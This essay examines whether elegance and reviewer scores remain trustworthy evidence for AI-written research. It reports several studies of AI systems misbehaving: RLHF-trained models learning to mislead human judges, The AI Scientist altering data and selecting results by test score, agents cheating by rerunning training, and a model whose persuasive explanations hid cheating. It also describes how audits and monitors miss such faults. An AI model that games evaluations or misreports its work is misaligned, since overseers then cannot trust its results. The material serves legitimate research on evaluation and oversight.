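The machine reviewers also caught mistakes. All three flagged one paper whose abstract did not match its contents, and one found a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in a table. A reader can find such contradictions within the paper, but other problems require checking outside sources. The organisers ran a separate program that searched the web for every cited work, and in 56% of submissions it flagged at least one reference as possibly invented. Another program found attempts to manipulate the machine reviewers in two papers.

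These models are more than a year old, but The AI Scientist's newer reviewer was also lenient towards papers that a conference had rejected. No reviewer can tell just from reading a paper whether its experiments took place. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that machine reviewers accepted fabricated papers at rates of up to 82%, often after raising concerns about their integrity.

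## Does elegance remain evidence once AI systems are trained to produce it?

A reviewer's score can indicate whether work is sound, as long as nobody has tailored the work to that reviewer. But developers now use such scores to pick the best of many AI-written results and to train the models that write them. Both uses weaken the score as evidence, in different ways.

### Picking the best of a thousand

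Suppose a system produces 1,000 results, of which 100 are sound, and a reviewer scores each for appeal. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 1 for the sound results and 0 for the flawed ones. Sound results are more appealing on average, but the two groups overlap a great deal.

The system keeps every result that scores above 2. About 16 of the 100 sound results pass (16%), along with about 20 of the 900 flawed ones (2.3%). Selection has raised the share of sound results from 10% to 44%.

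The results that pass are still overrated. Their average score is 2.4, but a second, equally good reviewer would give them an average of only 0.4 if the scatter within each group comes from chance variation between readings. The first reviewer was right on average about each group, but a result was more likely to pass if she happened to overrate it. This is the *optimiser's curse*, in which the best-looking of many options tends to be worse than it looks. The more options there are, the more luck is likely to have raised the winner's score.

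In this example, the curse inflates the elegance scores, but a higher score is still stronger evidence that a result is sound. Raising the bar from 2 to 3 would increase the share of sound results to 65%, although only three or four results would pass.

### Training for the score

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If developers reward a model for appeal, and it learns to present flawed results more attractively while its sound results stay the same, appeal becomes weaker evidence that a result is sound.

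| Flawed results | Sound results kept | Flawed results kept | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean appeal 0 (before training) | 16 | 20 | 44% |
| Mean appeal 1 | 16 | 143 | 10% |
| Mean appeal 1.5 | 16 | 278 | 5% |

When flawed work has a mean of 1, selection yields the same share of sound results as picking at random. At 1.5, an appealing result is less likely to be sound than a random one. Making the reviewer stricter by raising the threshold to 3 then lowers the share of sound results from 5% to less than 4%. Flawed work can score higher than sound work because it can leave out the awkward exceptions that a sound paper has to include.

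Training can make elegance less reliable as evidence even if the average flawed result becomes no more elegant. Suppose the mean elegance of flawed results stays at 0 but the standard deviation grows to 1.5, so that more of them are either very inelegant or very elegant. Of the results that clear a bar of 2, 16% are then sound. That share falls to 10% at a bar of 3 and 4% at a bar of 4, so a system that kept only its most elegant results would do worst.

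### When training improves the work too

A model rewarded for appeal may also learn to do better research. Suppose training raises the mean elegance of flawed work to 1, as in the second row of the table, but also increases the number of sound results from 100 to 500. Then 79 sound and 79 flawed results pass. Elegance is no longer evidence, because sound and flawed results are equally likely to have it. But an elegant result now has a 50% chance of being sound, up from 44% before training.

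Only a separate check of soundness can distinguish this good outcome from the bad one. In both, about 159 of the 1,000 results pass and the scores have the same spread, but 79 of the passing results are sound in the good outcome and 16 in the bad one.

The outcome depends largely on two conditions. The judge needs enough information to tell sound work from flawed work, since otherwise the reward cannot depend on soundness. The model also has to be capable of sound work, or it can raise its score only by making its work look better. The proof-shortening system of Gu and colleagues meets both conditions, because Lean checks every proof and the model starts from a proof that already works.

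### Learning to convince

Developers have trained chatbots on human approval for years, usually by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate a model's answers, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and the developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's scores are a proxy for people's ratings, which are a proxy for correctness.

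In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback affects people's ability to spot a model's mistakes. In one task, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The team tried two reward models for this task, one based on judgements of similar arguments and one based on the general preferences of chatbot users. In the other task, the model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest available tests.

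The team then asked 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering to judge the answers, and 10 students to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes, much less than it takes to read such a story. The students had ten minutes and could run the programs. The last two columns cover only cases that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work accepted before | Wrong work accepted after |
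|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the model was correct. On the stories, the untrained model's bad arguments often had obvious flaws, such as starting with one answer and ending with the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the model's invented evidence was more convincing. Consistency is part of what people admire in an elegant argument, but here it was no longer a sign of truth.

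The programs, by contrast, became more persuasive by becoming harder to read. The students had to rely on simple tests they wrote themselves, and wrong programs often passed those. In one case the trained model's program passed all the student's tests but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program. A reward for approval therefore favors whatever gets past the judge, which isn't always elegant.

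When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the story experiments. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model being trained received only the first few hundred tokens of each story, which, according to GPT-4o, were not enough to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

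They then gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer language model that could handle longer texts, and let it reason before answering. Training for approval now raised accuracy from 49%, about chance, to 72%.

To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but shortened the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from restoring the missing text. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the reasoning must explain part of the difference from the original result. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not ask people to judge the answers. They accept that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, but doubt only that the original experiments show how strong the effect is in normal training.

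These two studies used almost the same kind of reward, but one model learned mainly to sound right while the other learned to be right. The difference depended largely on whether the models could see the evidence.

Even when the evidence is available, a reward model can learn to reward the wrong qualities from people's ratings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested how much reward models and language models used as judges rely on features such as length, structure, jargon and vagueness. The models preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of cases and the longer one in 60.1%. Across all the features, they disagreed with the majority of human raters 39.4% of the time. The features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the trained models' preferences but −0.12 with people's, so the models rewarded qualities that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

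When a research idea is proposed, nobody has yet run the experiment that would show whether it works. Even a perfect judge can only estimate the idea's chances from its description.

### Taste learned from citations

To train such a judge, Tong and colleagues collected 2.1 million papers published through 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and around the same date. They kept a pair only if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the difference was at least 30% of the larger count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

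A language model, acting as the judge, then read the titles and abstracts of each pair, reasoned about them and predicted which paper had more citations. It earned a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The team tested the trained judge on 1,000 pairs of papers it had not seen, with larger differences in citations. An answer counted as correct only if the judge chose the right paper regardless of which was shown first, so random guessing would score about 25%. Training raised the accuracy of the largest judge of the newest type from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4 at 81.6%.

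The judge's improvement was not limited to papers from one period. Its accuracy on papers from 2025 rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. On submissions to a machine learning conference, its accuracy at predicting which of two papers reviewers had scored higher rose from 76.8% to 88.5%. On biology papers, which had not been part of its training, accuracy rose less, from 65.0% to 70.6%, as one would expect if taste is partly knowledge of a particular field.

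The second stage used a judge to train a model that proposes ideas:

1. The model read the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and wrote eight follow-up ideas, each in the form of a title and an abstract.
2. The judge compared every idea with every other, 28 comparisons in all.
3. Each idea earned a reward equal to the share of the other seven that it beat.
4. Training made the model more likely to write ideas like the winners.

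For this stage, the team used a smaller judge, whose accuracy had risen from 58.1% to 77.3%. After training on 4,000 papers, the larger of two idea generators beat its untrained version on 81.5% of 200 test papers.

### Who decided that the ideas were better?

Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, decided the winner by majority vote. Each model had to say which of the two "papers" had more citations, although neither existed. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas.

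They defend this method by noting that the three models together reached 84.4% accuracy on the citation test. But that test used real papers by researchers who had done the work, whereas the ideas came from a model trained to score well with a judge much like those three models. The reviewer's score in the example of the 1,000 results was also informative until training changed what she was reading.

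One of the team's comparisons adds to the doubt. When the reward came from a small language model with no training on citations, the idea generator still beat its untrained version 73.0% of the time. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement, so nearly three-quarters of the gain came without any learned scientific taste. Perhaps any reasonable judge helps a model find better ideas, or perhaps the generator mostly learned to produce what language models rate highly, since all three evaluators were language models. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

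The ideas themselves give some reason to suspect the second. In one, the trained model proposed a way to make AI systems explore more widely while they learn. The abstract it wrote claims improvements in mathematics, programming and science, but nobody had run the experiments. The untrained model invented results too, partly because the instructions asked for a typical academic abstract. A judge that reads only abstracts cannot penalise invented results. Gemini preferred the trained model's idea, calling it "more elegant, better-branded" and arguably more fundamental.

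A judge that predicted citations perfectly could still misjudge which papers are sound. Researchers cite a paper because they use its method, because everyone in the field knows it, or because they want to correct it. In one published example, the judge correctly picked Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models as more cited than a paper about extracting information from documents, and its reasoning gave weight to Google's fame. Fame doesn't fully explain the judge's accuracy, because training also improved accuracy on pairs linked to the same academic. But the pairs don't record which papers were correct, so a judge trained on them learns about soundness only as far as citations reflect it. A lab that wants to work on popular problems could reasonably use such a judge to sort its ideas before testing them.

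### Whose taste?

Citations average the choices of many researchers, who often disagree. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried to learn the taste of one researcher at a time. Their system scores each proposal from 0 to 3 on generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. Parsimony is the closest of these to elegance. A proposal scores 3 on it if a single unified idea replaces several separate or improvised parts.

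To compare two proposals, the system subtracts their scores on each criterion, multiplies each difference by a weight and adds the results, with extra rules for special cases. It starts with weights and rules for researchers in general, which came from language models that judged proposals with hindsight, including later findings and citations. The system then adjusts these weights and rules to one person's choices.

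Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made 15 choices for the system to learn from and 10 to test it. On a scale where 1 is perfect and confident choices count for more, the personal version scored 0.693, the general version 0.680, and the best of the other methods for learning personal preferences 0.642. The difference between the first two is worth about one of the 70 test choices, so the study is weak evidence that the system had learned anyone's individual taste.

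The disagreement between researchers is clearer. Two of them made opposite choices on the same pairs of proposals, although the system gave both the same scores. Different readers may therefore find different proposals the most elegant. Inglis and Aberdein found similar disagreement when they asked mathematicians about a single proof.

Such disagreement helps find errors. If two reviewers with independent reactions must both give a score above 2, only about three of the 1,000 results from before training pass. But 84% of the results that pass such a test are sound, compared with 44% for one reviewer, because a flawed result that appeals to one reviewer rarely appeals to the other. This protection could disappear if a system learns each reviewer's taste and tailors the work to it.

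Fan and colleagues also let 20 researchers from several fields explore proposals and recorded whether they ignored, inspected, refined or adopted each one. When the personal ranking disagreed with a simpler one and the researcher favoured one of the two proposals, they favoured the personal ranking's choice 68% of the time. So the system can find proposals that people want to work on, but the study did not test whether those proposals succeed.

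### After the experiments

The best evidence on that question comes from *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), a study in which 43 experts each carried out an idea for a new way of prompting language models. People had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The experts picked a topic, received a random idea on it without knowing its source, and spent an average of 103 hours on experiments and a four-page paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

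Other reviewers had already scored the same ideas from 1 to 10 on the proposals alone, which allows a direct comparison.

| | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the experiments and lower on every measure afterwards. Their overall score fell by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

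It is safer to conclude that the AI ideas lost their lead than that they ended up worse. If each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the AI ideas did significantly worse on everything except novelty. But the four or five reviews of each idea are not independent, and if each idea counts once, none of the final differences is significant.

Worse work by the experts on the AI ideas probably doesn't explain most of the fall, because reviewers rated the quality of the code as equal and found that both groups had followed the original ideas about equally closely. The experts did spend fewer hours on the AI ideas, 94 on average compared with 113, which might explain a little of the fall.

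On average, reviewers of the human proposals had predicted novelty, excitement and effectiveness almost perfectly, while reviewers of the AI proposals, using a similar form, had been far too optimistic. Experts may have learned to recognize promising ideas from the work of other experts, where an impressive proposal usually has some experience behind it. For individual ideas, the scores given before and after someone tried them were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to be less exciting afterward.

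The reviewers' comments help explain why. Before the experiments, many reviewers scored ideas on the assumption that the method would work. Afterwards, they saw that some methods barely improved on simple ones, took too much computing time or had not been compared with earlier work. Some AI proposals also included more work than anyone could finish in three months. Reviewers had praised one for its plan to have native speakers of several languages rate the results. The expert who carried it out used a language model instead, and a reviewer then criticised the paper for having no human evaluation. Experts dropped a human evaluation from six AI ideas in this way, but excluding those ideas did not change the study's conclusions.

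Si and colleagues measured the gap between how appealing reviewers found a model's ideas and how well those ideas worked. They studied one narrow area of research and a model that is now old, and they did not train the model on the reviewers' scores, so their study does not test Goodhart's law directly. Training such a model to please the same reviewers could widen the gap, unless the training also taught it which ideas work.

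Revision can create a similar problem, since an AI system can keep improving the text of an idea without testing it. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites of them. A judge that read only the final text rated the rewrite higher in ten cases, and giving the judge retrieval did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may really have been better. But the researchers had changed their ideas in response to experiments and papers, and the final text does not show which changes rest on evidence and which only make it read better.

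Si and colleagues suggest training reward models on the outcomes of past experiments. That would base the reward on results rather than first impressions, but the reward model would still be a proxy, and a system trained against it could learn to exploit its errors. They also suggest feeding the results of new experiments back to the model that proposes the ideas. This reward is harder to exploit because better wording cannot change the outcome of a well-designed experiment. But it requires far more expert work, about 100 hours per idea in their study, unless AI systems can run the experiments reliably themselves.

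## Which checks make an elegant AI result trustworthy?

Readers have to rely more on a result's elegance when they have fewer other ways to check it. The table orders results by how easily readers can check them without judging their elegance, starting with the easiest.

| Kind of result | What settles it | What elegance can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof assistant checks the steps, and people check that the statement is the intended one | Which approach to try first, and which of two valid proofs to teach |
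| Prediction | New data, preferably from outside the range of the old data | Which of two equally accurate formulas to use for everyday calculations |
| Experiment that others can rerun | The code, the logs and a repeat of the experiment | Which experiment to run first, and which of two equally good methods to adopt |
| Conceptual argument | Mostly the judgement of experts | Which argument deserves the work of turning it into something testable |

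### Commitments before the search

A formula's simplicity counts only if the language used to measure it was fixed beforehand, so researchers who use symbolic regression should write down the allowed symbols and the penalty for each before the search starts. Otherwise they could try several sets of symbols and report only the one that makes their preferred formula look simplest.

Researchers can also commit to a method and the reasons for it before they see the results. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that looked for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Before each training run, an agent wrote a short paper on its method, without results. The system froze the agent's paper and later published the results with it, so the agent could not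 invent a neater rationale afterwards. Another model compared the agent's paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way.

The agents tried 1,601 methods, and a language model rated the complexity of each. Later methods were more complex and scored higher. However, among methods from the same stage of a search, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed, so the added complexity probably did not cause the higher scores. When two methods score equally, one can reasonably choose the simpler one, which is also easier to check.

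### Test data from a different range

Researchers often hold back part of their data during a search and use it to test the result the search selects. This catches overfitting, but if the held-back data cover the same range as the rest, the test would miss an error like the one in the short pendulum formula, which appears only at larger swings.

Chen and colleagues hid a whole benchmark for each kind of bad behaviour. The agents worked to improve scores on three to five other benchmarks and never learned that the hidden one existed. For prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in text that a model is processing, the hidden test put the model in a new setting where it used software tools. For power seeking, the hidden test was a different set of games from the same collection, which is a weaker test.

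The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains did not carry over to the hidden one.

A hidden test becomes less useful once researchers use it to choose between methods. Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmarks to decide which of the leading methods to study further, so luck may have raised the chosen methods' scores. They therefore tested those methods again with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

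### How many candidates were there?

The bound of Blumer and colleagues shows why researchers should disclose how many candidates they discarded. In that bound, $2^k$ is the number of possible rules. If researchers test *N* finished rules on *m* hidden examples, *N* takes its place:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

Suppose a rule makes no mistakes on 1,000 hidden examples. With 95% confidence, its error rate is at most 0.3% if it was the only rule tested, 1% if it was one of 1,000, and 1.7% if it was one of a million. A perfect score is still impressive after a large search, but readers need to know how many rules were tested to judge it. These limits also assume that all the candidates existed before anyone saw the test results. A system that revises its candidates after each result needs fresh data for the final test.

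Chen and colleagues report that each winning method in their comparison with human researchers was the best of roughly 150, so its score is probably too high. If random error typically shifted each score by 3 points, the luckiest of 150 equally good methods would score about 8 points too high. An error of that size could not explain the agents' lead on deception. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%.

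The count should include repeated attempts. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those an agent had retrained the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. One of these reruns reached the top three for its behaviour.

### Code and logs

A paper may leave out what happened during an experiment. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for such omissions in two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and a version of The AI Scientist. They invented a task the systems could not have memorised, in which a program has to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes.

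In one experiment, researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data, so a legitimate method could score only about 80% or 70%. In five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist used only part of the data or made up its own, and four of those runs reported scores between 97% and 100%. The finished papers did not always mention that The AI Scientist had changed the data.

Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which results to report. They collected sets of five candidate projects in which the project that did best in training and validation also did best on the test data. Then they reversed the test scores. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist never chose the project with the worst training and validation results. Afterward, it chose that project 49% of the time. For Agent Laboratory, the rate rose from 1% to 10%. When a system selects projects by test score, the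 score is no longer an independent check, and a reader who sees only the chosen project cannot tell how it was selected.

The team tested whether more information would expose such faults by asking a language model to audit projects for four of them: a poor choice of benchmark, test data leaking into training, misleading measures of success, and selection by test score. For each fault, the model judged 200 projects, half of which had it.

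| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty projects caught | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

The F1 score, which combines the share of faults caught with the share of warnings that were right, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. The gain was largest for leaked test data, where correct verdicts rose from 45.5% to 80%.

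With the paper alone, the auditor's likelihood ratio was only 1.06, so a warning barely changed the probability of a fault. With logs and code, the ratio was 2.6. If one project in ten had a given fault, 22% of the flagged projects would have it, compared with about 3% of those that passed. Such an audit can help people decide where to look, but a warning alone is not enough reason to reject a paper.

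These figures may not apply to other faults. The researchers planted some of the faults, including leaked test data, by hand and gave the auditor specific instructions for finding each kind. They tested only two systems. An auditor also cannot find a fault that left no trace in the logs or code.

People can also misread logs. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact in which each run produced a couple of hundred code changes full of jargon. Researchers who looked through them often formed wrong impressions.

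Comparing specific claims with the code helps. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who writes as peralice describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 tasks that tempted it to cheat. The model's explanations were so convincing that peralice at first thought the program that flagged cheating had bugs. But the code used different numbers from the explanations, and the differences changed what the solutions did. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

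### Trying ideas before ranking them

Si and colleagues found that AI-written research ideas lost their lead over human ones once experts carried them out. A system can avoid relying on first impressions by trying ideas before ranking them, but this is practical only when each trial takes little computing time. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, training a method took about 30 minutes on one processor.

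They also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents learned from each result, while the researchers could not revise their ideas, so the comparison partly measures the value of feedback.

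The starting point of the search made little difference. The team started 30 new searches from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and both groups reached similar scores. A poor first choice does little harm when a system can test hundreds of methods, because the system soon moves on.

For flattery and power seeking, Chen and colleagues also tried screening ideas before testing them, letting an agent test a method only if a language model rated it novel enough. The winning methods scored at least as well as before on the benchmarks. In the simulated conversations, however, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on flattery. Screening for novelty helped widen the search, but only the tests showed which novel methods worked.

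Even a measurable goal can leave out something important. The agents' methods had to preserve general abilities, but instruction-following scores fell for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed because the check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

### When the only measure is expert opinion

Chen and colleagues could count how often a model deceived people, but there is no such measure of whether a safety research proposal is worth carrying out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton used expert opinion instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

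At first, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their pair about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more often than by chance. Agreement rose to 68% when the team counted only revised judgements that a researcher was strongly confident about. The team also required the two proposals' scores to differ by at least 2 points. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which other researchers would choose the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

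The best language model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the test cannot rank these models reliably. But it suggests that models that solve famous mathematical problems are still poor at predicting which safety proposals experts will prefer.

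Confident researchers tend to prefer the same proposals, but nobody carried the proposals out, so we don't know whether the preferred ones would succeed. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. A language model wrote every proposal, and the reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues were far too optimistic about AI-written proposals.

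A model could therefore disagree with the experts and be right, but these models' disagreements do not look like better judgement. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues showed them the same two proposals in the opposite order.

Recordings of the discussions show that more careful checking could resolve some of the disagreements. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 23%, the researchers made different predictions, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, which an experiment could help settle. But 21% came from different views about how much importance, novelty and practicality should count, which no experiment would settle.

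### Taste tested by experiments

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured a different kind of taste, the ability to choose good experiments for a given problem. In eight tasks typical of AI research, a model designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate model, the same for every participant, wrote the code, so coding skill did not affect the comparison. The score depended on how well the research turned out and how much computing it needed.

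The best human experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to do equally well. The plausible range is 1.15 to 4.37 times.

The contrast with TASTE may arise partly because Sherburn's models could learn from each experiment before planning the next. They also did not have to decide which problem was worth solving. Similarly, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

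### Reviewing work in the same style

Reviewers could reduce the influence of polished writing by comparing work written in the same style. For example, a program could rewrite every submission in plain language, at a similar length and with the same headings. Someone would have to check that the rewrites kept the caveats and did not hide mistakes.

TASTE gives some idea of what happens when proposals share a style, because the same system wrote and polished all of them. The experts' first judgements still agreed barely more often than chance. Giving proposals the same style can remove a misleading signal, but reviewers still need information about whether the idea works.

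Irrelevant information, as well as wording, can distract machine reviewers. Baig and colleagues had generated the proposals in answer to questions, and told the models not to focus on how well each proposal answered its question, but the models did anyway. When the team removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. That is only about three more correct answers, but hiding irrelevant information and showing each pair in both orders take little effort.

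### Arguments that no experiment settles

Expert judgement matters most for a *safety case*, a structured argument that an AI system is safe to use. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could produce catastrophically misleading safety cases even if no AI system tries to sabotage the work. Some of the research is hard to check, so it will contain errors that nobody notices.

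AI agents may make related errors because they share training data and methods. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 10% chance of missing a flaw. The chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000 if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten if they always miss the same flaws. Five favourable reviews from copies of the same model may therefore be little more reliable than one.

Strict tests can also measure the wrong thing. A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of aviation in the 1980s and 1990s. Engineers measured the reliability of automated systems in many ways, including formal verification, but aircraft still flew into the ground while their autopilots worked exactly as specified. Researchers who studied human behaviour had to point out that pilots could misunderstand what the automation was doing.

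Ordinary science also depends on asking whether a test measures the right thing. *Can we safely automate alignment research* includes the argument that feedback from experiments and proofs may not teach AI systems to ask this. But companies would have a commercial reason to develop the skill, since useful AI scientists would need it.

### Do strict checks discard good ideas?

A new idea has usually been developed less than its established rivals, so an early test may reject it for being unfinished. Too little data can also make a good idea test poorly, as when the Friedmann equation ranked low in the search by Bartlett and colleagues.

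*Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (Zhang, 2026) found that ranking unfinished ideas can be useless. A small language model wrote 16 rough ideas on each of ten topics. Ranking them produced none that met the standard for a strong idea. When the model instead chose four ideas per topic at random and developed them, about 22 of the 40 were strong and distinct. The evidence is weak because the same model wrote and judged the ideas and nobody carried them out, so the extra work may have improved only the descriptions.

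Researchers' careers can create a similar problem. In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Braun argues that jobs and funding favour unambitious work, and thanks people who took risks on ideas that have not succeeded. A commenter who writes as Buck replies that pursuing such ideas also takes people away from other work. Buck gives the example of research into the inner workings of neural networks, and wishes researchers in that field had been more careful in claiming progress towards ambitious goals.

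Pursuing every rejected idea would take a lot of resources. Suppose 20 of 1,000 ideas are good, and an early test passes half of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. About one in six of the ideas that pass is good, compared with one in 94 of those that fail. Finding a good idea among the rejects would take about 16 times as many full trials as finding one among the ideas that passed, which makes sense only if the rejected ideas take far fewer resources to try or would be much more valuable if they worked.

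Researchers can still set aside part of their budget for ambitious ideas that fail an early test, as long as they don't present those ideas as findings. They can also list the candidates they rejected and explain why. Readers can then judge how much selection went into the chosen result, and other researchers can return to a rejected idea when better data arrive.
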